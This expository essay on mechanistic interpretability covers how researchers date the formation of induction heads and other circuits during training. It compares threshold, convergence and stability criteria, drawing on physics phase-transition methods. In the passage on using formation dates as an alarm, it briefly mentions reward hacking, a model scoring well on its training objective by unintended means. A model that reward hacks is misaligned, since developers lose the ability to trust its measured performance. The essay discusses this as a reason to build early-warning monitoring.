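# Criteria for deciding when a learned mechanism has formed during neural network training

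## What it means to say that a mechanism has formed

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps over many examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations those weights carry out, use "mechanism" or "circuit" to mean a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The weights start out random, so the mechanism is absent at first and must form during training. Researchers often date its formation, usually by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model has processed by then. The date depends on the quantity they measured and the rule they applied to it, and changing either can shift the date substantially.

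### The induction head

Most work on dating when a mechanism forms concerns the induction head, which occurs in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's layers contain attention heads. At each position in a text, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among that position and the earlier ones, and copies information from the positions that receive attention.

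When a text contains the token sequence A B ... A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the probability of B as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines the head by these two behaviours, prefix matching and copying, and tests for them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the model cannot succeed by having memorised that B tends to follow A in ordinary text.

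Real heads fit the definition imperfectly. Their scores form a continuum, with one group of heads clearly above chance. In a replication published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced an induction head's attention with an idealised version that covered only the first token and exact A B ... A matches. This recovered about 65% of the performance that the model loses when the head's contribution is removed, so the textbook rule accounts for most, but not all, of that contribution.

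A single head normally cannot do the job alone. How much a head attends to a position depends only on what the network has stored at that position and at the one doing the attending. At B, the network has at first stored only B, with nothing to show that A came before it. An earlier head, called a "previous-token head", has to copy information about the preceding token into each position. The induction head can then match the current A to the position of B, which now carries the information "preceded by A". The mechanism is a pair of heads in different layers, so ordinary one-layer transformers never form it.

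Olsson and colleagues found evidence of a variation in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, in which the earlier head retrieves the position of the previous A and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. They also built a modified transformer in which each position's key (the vector that a head matches against when it allocates attention) is a learned blend of its own key and the previous position's key. This modification replaces the previous-token head, and one-layer models that have it form induction heads.

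The usual measurement is the prefix-matching score. One feeds the model a random sequence **x** of length |**x**|, repeated twice, and records how much attention a given head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came after the same token in the first. In the notation of Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the score of head *h* in layer *l* is

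$$\mathrm{PS}^{(h,l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{x}|}\sum_{i=|\mathbf{x}|+1}^{2|\mathbf{x}|}\alpha^{(h,l)}\left(x_i,\; x_{i-(|\mathbf{x}|-1)}\right)$$

where α is the attention from the first position to the second. If the sequence is K P T K P T, the length is 3, the second K sits at position 4, and the formula picks out position 2, which holds P. A perfect prefix matcher scores 1. A head with no such tendency scores slightly above 0: with the 50-token sequences that Aoyama and colleagues use, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, the average of 1/*i* over positions 51 to 100. Olsson and colleagues used a somewhat different test, 25 random tokens repeated four times and averaged over ten examples, so scores from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

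The score covers only half of the definition because it measures where a head attends but not how the head affects the prediction.

### What Olsson and colleagues saw during training

To follow a mechanism through training, researchers apply the same measurement to a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during the run, and plot the results in order. Olsson and colleagues did this for 34 transformers. They trained their small models, which had one to six layers, on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 checkpoints of each, roughly one every 50 million tokens. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, saved at doubling intervals, for each of their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

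In every model with more than one layer, several things changed together during a short period early in training. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply. The team measured in-context learning as how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. This difference grew from less than 0.15 nats (a nat is a unit of prediction loss) to roughly 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. The loss curve, which otherwise declined smoothly, had a small bump. The team called these changes a phase change and placed it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

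Their argument that induction heads *cause* the jump in in-context learning is supported by an intervention as well as by timing. The modified architecture described above made induction heads possible in one-layer models and made them form earlier in deeper ones, and the jump shifted to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points to the same conclusion at a much smaller scale. It tracked 19 quantities that summarise the weights of a small model trained on a synthetic task. Three grew large, and these together make up an induction head and account for the drop in loss as they grow. For large language models, the 2022 evidence was only correlational, and Olsson and colleagues warned that it is less surprising for two changes to coincide when there are only 15 points in time to examine.

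### Dates that disagree

Besides the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the 2022 paper gives one of approximately 1 to 3 billion for the phase change in its description of the small models. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, place the change at about 64 million tokens in GPT-2-style models they trained and at about 2 billion in Pythia, a public family of models with many early checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues cite the discrepancy between the two ranges, 1 to 3 billion and 64 million to 2 billion, as unresolved and as the motivation for their own study.

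Part of the disagreement reflects real differences in when the models developed. Aoyama and Wilcox found that batch size, the number of sequences processed before each weight update, affects when the mechanism forms, and Pythia was trained with very large batches. But the studies also used different rules for dating it. Olsson and colleagues chose their window from the slope of the in-context learning curve, so strictly speaking it marks a change in behaviour, though the head scores also rise within it. Aoyama and Wilcox took the first checkpoint at which a score exceeded a fixed level.

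A third rule gives figures outside both ranges. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, dates formation to the point when the ratio of a head's attention on the induction target to its attention on other positions passes a high threshold. In OLMo 1B, another open model, that happens at 23 billion tokens. In a sister model, OLMoE, it has already happened by 20 billion, the earliest public checkpoint. Aoyama and colleagues left the OLMo models out because they expected the event to be over before the first available checkpoint, which they put at 4 billion tokens. The two studies could both be right, since they used different criteria.

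Secondary accounts can also introduce errors. A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, places Olsson and colleagues' transition between 2 and 2.5 billion tokens, which is not what the paper reports.

### Four things "formed" can mean

Part of the trouble is that the word covers at least four different events.

The earliest is onset, the point at which the score rises above its noise floor and stays there. The noise floor is the range over which the score fluctuates when the mechanism is absent. For the prefix-matching score, it lies around the 0.014 computed above, or somewhat higher if one tracks the best of many heads. At onset the mechanism is first detectable, but it may still be far too weak to matter to the model's predictions.

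More often, researchers mean that the score has passed a set level. Aoyama and Wilcox use a rule of this kind, as does Xu. A level is easy to state and apply, but passing it does not guarantee that the head does the job or that its score will stay high. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that 12 of 128 heads in an ordinarily trained model reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. Many heads' scores spiked early and then decayed. Two of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the correct token. Olsson and colleagues had noticed a few heads like this in their own larger models.

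In a stricter sense, a mechanism has formed when the model relies on it. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative, and measuring how much worse the model performs. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single attention heads across the checkpoints of their small models. In the attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Those models therefore began to rely on induction heads at roughly the time the heads began to form. This may not be true of other models, and the team considered the evidence only suggestive for models that also had feed-forward layers.

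The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating a head in the finished model shows that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, but not whether the head's formation originally produced the behaviour. Finding when the model began to rely on the head therefore requires ablations at many checkpoints. The result also depends on how the ablation is done. The version that Olsson and colleagues plotted blanks a head's output but keeps every later head's attention pattern as it was in the intact model. A previous-token head whose only role is to steer the induction head's attention would therefore look dispensable, even though the induction head would have nothing to match without it.

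Finally, "formed" can mean that the mechanism has stopped changing. A flat curve can mislead here. Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning hold at 0.4 nats for most of training and noted that much might still be changing underneath. Xu's results suggest that the mechanism does keep changing. Of all the heads that pass the induction threshold either when the circuit first appears or at the end of training, only about a third pass it at both points.

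Two kinds of rules can date formation in these senses. A threshold rule dates it to when the score passes a set level. A level just above the noise floor gives the onset, and a higher one gives something closer to maturity. A convergence rule dates formation to the point after which the score, or the set of components, changes by no more than a chosen tolerance. Either rule can use prefix-matching scores or the size of an ablation effect, so reliance has no separate rule. Physicists use similar quantities, called order parameters, to distinguish states of matter, and descriptions of "phase changes" in training borrow from physics.

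### What a date is for

Which sense is the right one depends on what one wants to do with the date.

One use of an onset date is to trace a mechanism to the data that produced it. Text that appeared in training after onset cannot have caused the onset, so an early, precise date narrows the search, while a convergence date would include perhaps billions of irrelevant tokens. Training data was also a possible confound in the 2022 study, because all of its models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. An unusual stretch of text might therefore have caused the shared date. Olsson and colleagues retrained their small models on a different dataset of books and saw the phase change again, which makes that explanation unlikely.

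Another is to put two events in order, or to show that they coincide. Aoyama and Wilcox wanted to know why language models' predictions match human reading times increasingly well early in training, then stop improving or get worse. Earlier work had tied the turning point to a fixed amount of text, about 2 billion tokens. When they moved the phase change by varying the batch size, the turning point moved with it in three of the four collections of reading data, a shift that a fixed token count cannot explain.

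Deciding which of two mechanisms formed first, though, requires comparable rules for dating them. Xu concludes that in OLMo 1B induction heads form long before attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of content. Xu dates induction heads to 23 billion tokens, when heads begin to pass a threshold, and attention sinks to 264 billion, when half of all heads in the model have become sinks. Xu also reports that the first sink appears at 10 billion tokens, before the induction date. That early sink seems not to have lasted, since the count at 52 billion tokens is zero, so Xu's order may well be correct. But it depends on counting the first crossing for induction heads and disregarding it for attention sinks.

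Dating a mechanism's formation also helps researchers decide which checkpoints to study. Ablating every head at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Aoyama and Wilcox used only five checkpoints around the transition. Researchers need checkpoints from the rise itself to study how the mechanism came together, but to describe the circuit that users of the model will encounter, they should wait until the components have settled. In Xu's results, that happens much later than the first crossing.

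The last use is as an alarm. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that if capabilities can appear abruptly during training, so can unwanted behaviour, such as reward hacking (scoring well on the training objective by unintended means). A developer watching for such a mechanism would want to know at onset, and would have to decide using only the checkpoints saved so far. This rules out convergence rules almost by definition, since nobody can tell that a score has stopped changing until more training has gone by. It also makes the definition of onset less useful, because a developer has to wait for later checkpoints to confirm that the score *stays* above its noise floor, and each one delays the warning.

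## What the physics of order parameters offers

Iron loses its magnetism as it heats up. In any real measurement, the change spreads over a range of temperatures, but reference tables list only one. Physicists have methods for choosing that temperature and for checking whether a true transition occurs. One of their simplest equations yields both threshold rules and convergence rules, so we can calculate the gap between the dates these rules give.

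### Order parameters and control parameters

Each atom in iron acts as a tiny magnet. When the iron is hot, thermal motion keeps the atoms pointing in random directions, so their effects cancel. Below about 770 °C, thermal motion is too weak to stop neighbouring atoms from lining up, and most atoms within a region point the same way. Let *m* be the average alignment in a region, which is 0 when the directions are random and 1 when every atom points the same way. Physicists call *m* an order parameter, a scalar that is near zero in one regime and clearly nonzero in another. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter changes to move the iron between regimes.

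The prefix-matching score fits this loose definition. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter one, in which an order parameter is the variable that remains after averaging over all the microscopic detail, and the behaviour of the whole depends on it alone. The paper derives such variables for a single attention head. Olsson and colleagues chose the prefix-matching score because it matches their definition of an induction head; they did not derive it from a theory.

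Iron shows both of the main kinds of transition. When it cools with no external magnetic field, *m* moves away from zero steeply but without a jump, so the transition is continuous (or "second-order"). When the iron is held below 770 °C and an external field is slowly reversed, the magnetisation jumps from one direction to the other, which is a first-order transition. The difference matters for dating because a sensitive measurement could detect the small values of *m* that a continuous transition passes through and a first-order one skips.

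### Why a finite system has no exact transition point

The sharp corner in the textbook curve, where *m* is exactly zero on one side and positive on the other, exists only for an infinite magnet. In a finite magnet, the average size of *m* is a sum over finitely many arrangements of the atoms, each with a weight that varies smoothly with temperature. The sum is therefore smooth too, so the curve has no corner and no single temperature stands out as the transition. Physicists call this finite-size rounding. Atoms pointing up and down also don't cancel completely in a finite magnet, so *m* has a noise floor, much as the prefix-matching score does. If 100 atoms point up or down at random, the average size of *m* is about 0.08, and for a million atoms it is about 0.0008.

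The measured curve alone does not determine a transition point, so physicists use an operational definition, which is a rule for calculating the point from the curve. They then check whether other reasonable rules give similar values and whether those values get closer together in larger systems.

Yadid, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks*, did this for a simulated sheet of superconducting segments. Each segment loses its resistance at a slightly different temperature, and a segment that still has resistance heats its neighbours. The team located the critical temperature in four ways:

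- the overall resistance crosses one tenth of its normal value;
- the resistance curve is steepest;
- an unbroken superconducting path across the sheet appears or disappears;
- the simulation needs the most iterations to settle.

The four estimates agreed within the scatter between random versions of the sheet, and this scatter was smaller for larger sheets. The first criterion is a threshold rule, and the second resembles how Olsson and colleagues used the slope of the in-context learning curve to choose their window. The third is structural and depends on whether the parts connect, regardless of the resistance. Rules based on such different criteria could easily have disagreed, so their agreement is good evidence that the critical temperature is a property of the sheet rather than a result of the choice of rule.

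An onset can also shift because of the axis one measures it on. In *Morphology of frozen labyrinths from irreversible threshold dynamics* (2026), a single-author preprint, Levy simulated a grid of sites in one of two states. A site that differs from the weighted majority around it may switch, but only once. If the starting mix is close to even, the grid freezes into a labyrinth of both states; if one state starts well ahead, it takes over. The boundary between these outcomes, expressed as a starting percentage, moves closer to 50% as the sites interact over longer distances. Levy therefore replaced the percentage with a standardised bias,

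$$z_0 \simeq 2\sqrt{\pi}\,(2p_0-1)\,\sigma,$$

where *p*₀ is the starting share of one state and σ the range of interaction. This is the average pull that a site feels from the leading state, divided by the random variation in that pull. A 55:45 mix gives a bias of about 1.4 when σ is 4 and about 5.7 when σ is 16, so the same percentage can be a slight lead in one grid and an overwhelming one in another. On the new axis the boundary stayed put over a fourfold range of σ. Tokens seen may be a similarly awkward axis for training, given that Aoyama and Wilcox could move the phase change along it by altering the batch size.

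Sometimes the checks show that there is no transition. *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train simulated foragers that can see one another but not their food. The control parameter is how far a forager can see. Foragers that can see only a short distance search alone. Beyond a certain range, their success rate jumps. They turn at random until a recently successful forager comes into view, then head straight for it. They also cluster, although nothing rewards them for it. On a plot, this looks like a phase transition.

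The team then added foragers and enlarged the area to keep their density constant. They still found a clear onset, but the range of sight over which the change took place did not narrow towards zero. It would in a true transition, where only the system's finite size makes the change gradual. They concluded that the change is a crossover, a rapid passage from one regime to another that stays smooth however large the system becomes. One can still date a crossover, but different rules for doing so may give different answers even in arbitrarily large systems, because there is no exact value for them to approach.

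### Both kinds of rule from one equation

Near a continuous transition, physicists describe a magnet by a function *S*(*m*) that is lowest at the alignment the magnet will settle into. If "up" and "down" are equivalent, *S* can contain only even powers of *m*. The simplest useful version, which goes back to the physicist Lev Landau, is

$$S(m) = -\frac{\varepsilon}{2}m^2 + \frac{b}{4}m^4, \qquad b>0.$$

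Suppose that *m* moves downhill on this curve at a speed equal to the slope. Then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\frac{dS}{dm} = \varepsilon m - b m^3.$$

The first term changes *m* in proportion to its current size, and the second limits its growth once *m* is large. A small alignment shrinks to zero if ε is negative, but if ε is positive it grows until the two terms balance at *m* = √(ε/*b*).

To turn this into dates, let *u* = *m*². Multiplying the equation by 2*m* gives

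$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2\varepsilon u - 2b u^2,$$

the logistic equation, which produces an S-shaped curve. Its final value is *u*_final = ε/*b*, and from a starting value *u*₀ the solution is

$$u(t) = \frac{u_{\text{final}}}{1 + \left(\dfrac{u_{\text{final}}}{u_0} - 1\right)e^{-2\varepsilon t}}.$$

Setting *u*(*t*) equal to a fraction *f* of the final value and solving for the time gives

$$t_f = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\left[\left(\frac{u_{\text{final}}}{u_0}-1\right)\frac{f}{1-f}\right].$$

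In this model, threshold and convergence rules use the same curve at different heights. A threshold rule uses a small or moderate *f*, while a convergence rule uses an *f* close to 1. For example, if the tolerance is 1% of the final value, the curve has converged when it reaches *f* = 0.99. The table gives the dates, in steps, for three settings that all end at *u* = 1.

| Fraction of final *u* | ε = *b* = 0.01, *m*₀ = 0.01 | ε = *b* = 0.01, *m*₀ = 0.001 | ε = *b* = 0.005, *m*₀ = 0.01 |
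|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 351 | 581 | 701 |
| 50% | 461 | 691 | 921 |
| 90% | 570 | 801 | 1,141 |
| 99% | 690 | 921 | 1,381 |

In the first setting, a 10% threshold puts formation at step 351, and a 1% convergence tolerance puts it at step 690. The curve has no noise and both rules use the same measurement, so the whole difference comes from the choice of *f*.

The second setting has a weaker start, which delays every date by about 230 steps, so its lag behind the first setting is the same under every rule. The third setting halves the growth rate, and its lag behind the first depends on the rule, rising from 351 steps at the 10% mark to 690 at the 99% mark. A statement such as "the mechanism forms 350 steps later in model B" would then be true only under the 10% rule.

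The result also depends on the quantity measured. In the first setting, *m* reaches 10% of its final value at step 231, 120 steps before *m*² does, although both are valid order parameters for the same change.

All these times contain the factor 1/(2ε), so they grow without limit as ε approaches zero, which physicists call critical slowing down. At ε = 0 the approach to the final value is no longer exponential. If *u* starts at 1 with *b* = 0.01, it needs 4,950 steps to fall to 0.01 and another 45,000 to fall to 0.001. With ε at −0.01, the fall to 0.01 takes only 196 steps. The fourth criterion in the superconductor study uses this slowness, since a simulation needs the most iterations near the transition. The same slowness can mislead a convergence rule, because a slowly settling curve can look flat from one checkpoint to the next while it is still far from its final value.

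The equation is only an illustration, and training need not obey it. It allows only a smooth rise to a plateau, but many heads' prefix-matching scores spike and then decay. The score also cannot go below zero, so it has no obvious counterpart to the symmetry between up and down that removed the odd powers of *m*.

### Dating the loss of stability

A third criterion from physics is the point at which ε changes from negative to positive, which comes earlier than the other two. Until then, the disordered state is stable and any trace of alignment dies out, but afterward even the smallest trace grows. This criterion marks when the new state becomes possible, and alignment takes longer to grow to a visible size. If ε rises through zero by 0.0001 per step, with *b* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.01 at the crossing, *m*² takes about 260 more steps to rise from 0.0001 to 0.1.

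Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, a single-author preprint, uses a criterion of this kind. Yang attaches a probe to a network's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally for each input) and trains the probe alongside the network without influencing it. The probe is a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that describes data as a set of round clusters of equal size. Its precision β is the inverse of each cluster's variance, so a high β means tight clusters. Initially all the cluster centres sit together at the average of the data. Yang calculates when that arrangement stops being stable:

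$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where λ_max is the variance of the hidden states along the direction in which they spread most. If the clusters are wider than the data in that direction, the centres stay together. Once they are narrower, the centres move apart. Near this point the separation follows the cubic equation above, with β − β_c in place of ε and a noise term added. The ratio β/β_c therefore passes 1 when the undivided state loses stability, and one can compute it during training without any labels.

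The clearest test uses grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later and rather abruptly, starts getting unseen examples right. Yang trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, with three runs per setting. The ratio passed 1 at about step 37, the networks had memorised the training set by about step 250, and they generalised at about step 8,900.

Yang then varied weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.1 delayed generalisation to about step 147,000. With no weight decay, the ratio still passed 1 at step 36, but none of the three networks generalised within 50,000 steps.

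The crossing therefore fails as a date for formation in this setting, because it occurred in every run at nearly the same step, whether or not the network went on to generalise. Yang treats it as the point at which a network becomes eligible to generalise and uses weight decay to explain the delay before generalisation, which is a fair reading of the data. But the cubic equation alone does not explain the delay. Under the equation, growth is faster the further β lies above β_c, yet the ratio ended highest in the networks that never generalised.

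The crossing also depends on the probe. Yang chose both the starting value of the probe's precision and the learning rate at which it rises, and the instability is in the probe's clustering, not in the network's weights. In some networks, there is no crossing that can be dated. A probe on the raw hidden states of Pythia-160M, a small language model, is past the critical point from the outset, because those states spread far more in one direction than in the others. An image network on a ten-class dataset was past it at random initialisation, so the criterion would date formation to before the network had learned anything.

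The "lottery" of the title comes from an experiment in which Yang did see a crossing in a language model. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few "features". Yang scored each feature by how consistently the 100 tokens that activate it most belong to one part of speech, then compared the ranking of features at different steps with the final ranking. Yang dated the onset to step 261 of 20,000, using the peak of a separate measure of how much each class scatters rather than the crossing. The correlation with the final ranking was 0.03 at step 46, 0.16 at the onset, 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 at step 10,000. Features began to take on their final character near the onset, but most of the change came later, so a convergence rule would give a much later date.

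### Metastability and random waiting times

In a first-order transition, the old state can remain stable after a better one becomes available. For example, if a weak downward field is applied to a magnet below 770 °C whose atoms point up, the atoms would have less energy if they all turned over. But a small patch of turned atoms usually shrinks away, because its edge adds energy. Only a patch above a certain size grows. Until thermal motion happens to produce one, the magnet is metastable, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances but not in its lowest-energy state.

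The waiting time is random because it depends on a chance event. If the probability of that event is the same at every moment, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. About one magnet in ten would flip in under a tenth of the average time, and one in twenty would take more than three times the average. Because the magnets flip at different times, no rule could assign them all the same date.

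An extra term in *S* is enough to produce this behaviour, as Lavie and colleagues explain. With all the coefficients but one fixed, an example is

$$S(m) = \frac{6r\,m^2 - 3m^4 + 2m^6}{12}.$$

As *r* gradually decreases, a second minimum appears at a nonzero *m* once *r* falls below 0.25. At *r* = 0.1875 the two minima are equally deep, and the lowest point jumps from *m* = 0 to about 0.87. But *m* = 0 remains a minimum until *r* reaches zero, so at least three points could count as the transition: when the new state becomes possible, when it becomes the better one, and when the old state becomes unstable. At *r* = 0.1875 a barrier about 0.01 high separates the minima. The chance of crossing it falls roughly as exp(−Λ × height), where Λ grows with the size of the system. This factor is about one in 33,000 for Λ = 1,000 and about one in a billion for Λ = 2,000. A large system can therefore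 stay in the old state long after the new one has become better.

Lavie and colleagues find two competing minima of this kind in a theory of how attention learns to copy. Their model is a single attention head that must output, at each position, the token before it. The previous-token head, which is the first half of the induction circuit, does the same thing. They calculate how probable each attention pattern is, given the training data and a prior preference for small weights, instead of following training step by step. *S* is the negative logarithm of that probability. The control parameter is the number of training sequences, and the order parameter is the strength of the copying pattern.

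With ordinary attention, one minimum corresponds to spreading attention almost evenly and the other to copying. At about 300 training sequences, the copying minimum becomes the deeper one, the order parameter jumps, and the loss drops abruptly. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, closely matched the calculation.

The result changes without the softmax, the step that turns a head's raw scores into attention weights that sum to one. In this "linear" attention, a tendency to attend evenly to all positions grows continuously from zero, beginning at about 23 sequences in the theory. Copying then gradually replaces it, a change that Lavie and colleagues class as a crossover. They estimate that the even pattern becomes unstable to copying at about 322 sequences, but its measured strength begins to decline only beyond about 400.

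They conclude that the onset of copying in ordinary attention gives no advance warning, whereas growing fluctuations precede a continuous transition. That would be a problem for a developer who wants an alarm. However, their calculation compares networks trained on different amounts of data, so it provides little information about the steps within one run. It also identifies the most probable pattern regardless of whether an optimiser reaches it, so it does not predict waiting times. In their experiments, all the runs with ordinary attention reached the best minimum, so none showed it stuck in the wrong one. A random wait is a general feature of first-order transitions, but it is not known whether this explains the timing of real copy heads.

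Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed is one way to look for a barrier. Escape over a barrier should give widely scattered formation times. Growth from an unstable state should give much closer ones, because *t_f* depends only logarithmically on the starting value: making *m*₀ ten times smaller delayed formation by just 230 steps. Yang's preprint calls the long plateau before grokking metastable, but it describes a slow departure from an already unstable state, with no barrier. The scatter is consistent with that description, since the standard deviation across runs was about 10% of the mean at the highest weight decay and at most 31% at the others, well below the 100% that an exponentially distributed wait would give. However, three runs per setting are too few to settle the matter.

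### Where the analogy stops

When physicists measure a magnet's transition, they hold each temperature until *m* settles, so that *m* depends on the temperature and not on how the magnet got there. Training time is not a proper control parameter in this sense, because the network never settles at one step before moving to the next, and its score depends on the whole path so far. The copy-head theory does have a proper control parameter, the number of training sequences, since each value has its own fully trained network. In language model pretraining, the amount of data seen and the number of updates usually rise together, so a curve plotted against tokens cannot separate their effects.

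For the same reason, a flat curve does not show that the system has reached its preferred state. Levy compared the switch-once grid with one whose sites can switch repeatedly. Both lower their energy on the same landscape, but the switch-once grid can freeze early, with some sites stuck in a state that their neighbours oppose. Something similar could happen in training when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls towards zero at the end of a run. The score would then stop changing because the weights had stopped moving.

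A steep rise doesn't establish a phase transition either. In the worked example, *u* rises steeply around step 461, but ε is constant throughout, so nothing about the system changes at that moment. *u* was already growing exponentially and only then became large enough to see. A logarithmic time axis, which is common in plots of training runs, makes the rise look even sharper. In the first setting, *u* goes from 10% to 90% while the step count grows by a factor of only 1.6.

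The scoring method can also create a jump. In an example from Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, an ability improves smoothly with the logarithm of scale, but the benchmark records only whether it exceeds a pass mark, so the score jumps from 0 to 1. Zhao distinguishes such artefacts from finite-size effects and the real formation of a mechanism, which can also produce an apparent jump.

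Even a real jump does not show which kind of transition occurred. In the superconducting sheets, the resistance jumps both when a local patch spreads and when a failure cascades through the whole sheet. Yadid and colleagues had to distinguish the two by the shape of the curve just above the jump, and they warn that the fit is sensitive to the choice of critical temperature.

As the foraging study shows, better evidence would come from measuring the width of the change in systems of increasing size and checking whether it shrinks towards zero. For induction heads, that would mean training increasingly large models and saving closely spaced checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues had a wide enough range of model sizes, but too few checkpoints of the larger models to show whether the rise gets narrower as models grow.

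## Choosing what to measure

To follow an induction head through training, researchers can measure where the head attends, what its output adds to the prediction, or how well the whole model continues a repeated sequence. These measures can rise at different times, and in some models one rises while another stays low. The choice of measure can therefore change the estimated date of formation, even if the rule for choosing that date stays the same.

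### Attention, output and behaviour

Aoyama and colleagues compared four metrics, all calculated on a random token sequence that appears twice in a row. One is the prefix-matching score, which measures how much a head attends to the token it should copy. The score is specific to a single head, but it doesn't measure what the head does with that token.

Logit attribution covers the next step. A logit is the raw score a network gives each possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. A transformer adds the output of every head to a running total, then turns the total into logits. One can pass a single head's output through that last step alone:

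$$C = \left(x^{(h,l)}W_O\right)U$$

Here *x* is the output of head *h* in layer *l*, *W_O* is the matrix that writes it into the running total, and *U* is the matrix that turns the total into logits. Aoyama and colleagues centre these contributions, keep the positive ones, and compare the correct token's contribution with those of the other tokens in the test sequence. The resulting score measures only the head's direct effect on the output. A head that works by changing what later layers do, such as the previous-token head, can score near zero even if it is essential.

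The other two metrics measure the whole model's behaviour, which the paper calls associative recall. Accuracy is the share of positions in the second copy where the model ranks the correct token first. Mean rank is the correct token's average place in the model's ranking of all 50,257 tokens. Accuracy stays at zero even if the correct token climbs from last place to second. In the model with the largest batch size, recall appeared to have failed when measured by accuracy, although the mean rank had improved abruptly. Neither metric identifies the components responsible, so a model that continues repeated text by some other mechanism would score just as well.

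The metrics mostly agree on *whether* induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on text they generated from English token-pair statistics, varying how often a token recurs in a passage and how reliably the same token follows it each time. Prefix matching and logit attribution gave the same boundary between models with and without induction heads. But near that boundary, some models had strong heads by both metrics and still had low recall accuracy.

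The metrics disagreed more sharply on artificial languages in which the next token does not depend on the current one, except through repetitions the team added when generating the text. When repetition was heavy, prefix-matching scores stayed low but logit attribution and both recall metrics were high, so anyone measuring only prefix matching would have concluded that no mechanism had formed. The team could not explain the disagreement and suggests that heads with this pattern of scores may reveal an alternative mechanism.

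### Separating the order parameter from the outcome

Researchers often date the formation of a mechanism to explain something else, such as the jump in in-context learning. The order parameter must then be different from the outcome being explained. If they use a rise in recall accuracy both as the sign that induction heads have formed and as the outcome to be explained, the two dates will coincide in every model, whatever happened inside it.

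Prefix matching meets the requirement because attention can change without the predictions changing, and vice versa. Logit attribution meets it only in part because, apart from a final rescaling, the logits are the sum of every component's direct contribution. When a head contributes more to the correct token's logit, that logit rises unless another component offsets the increase. Logit attribution and recall rising together is therefore weaker evidence of a causal link than prefix matching and recall rising together.

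Behavioural metrics are still the right choice for measuring the outcome itself. A developer who only needs to know whether a model can do something can use them alone.

### A law for the date of emergence

Aoyama and colleagues presented their study at ICML 2026, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, each on a billion tokens of English web text, and saved 30 checkpoints per model. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences and the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence, from 4 to 2,048. They fitted a three-segment line to each metric's curve and took the first bend as the point of emergence. Models with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens never formed induction heads, which left 29 models. Six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters brought the total to 35.

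A regression on the logarithms gave this law for prefix matching:

$$U = e^{13.26}\,B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62}$$

*U* is the number of updates before emergence, *B* the batch size and *C* the context size. The constant is about 574,000. Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by about 35%.

The data rule out a large effect of model size on emergence, but not a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent on model size runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a model a hundred times larger could need anywhere from 45% fewer updates to 78% more. The team found no significant effect, but that does not establish its conclusion that emergence is independent of model size.

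The team also looked at how steeply the score rose after emergence. Changing the batch size moved the onset but had no consistent effect on the slope. A smaller context delayed the onset and flattened the slope. When they kept batch and context fixed and reduced the share of passages containing a repeated token pair, the slope fell but the onset did not move significantly. Less repetition would therefore seem to delay formation if formation is defined as reaching a higher score, but not if it is defined as the onset.

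The correlation between the law's predicted and observed dates in tokens is 0.986. This overstates the law's accuracy, because the number of tokens is *U* × *B* × *C*, and the known quantity *B* × *C*, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million, enters both sides. Cross-validation is more informative. The team fitted the law to 28 models, predicted the number of updates for the other seven, and repeated this for five splits. The *R*² on the held-out models, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing their average, was between 0.77 and 0.93 for prefix matching but fell as low as 0.59 for mean rank. Even these figures may be somewhat too high. All six Pythia models share one batch size and one context size, so the fit may already have included a held-out Pythia model's configuration.

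The team then trained models in six configurations with three random seeds each. Their table appears to give the dates as base-10 logarithms of the number of updates. If so, the standard deviation between seeds was only about 2% to 16%. Random escape over a barrier would have spread the dates far more widely, so random waiting can explain little of the timing in these models.

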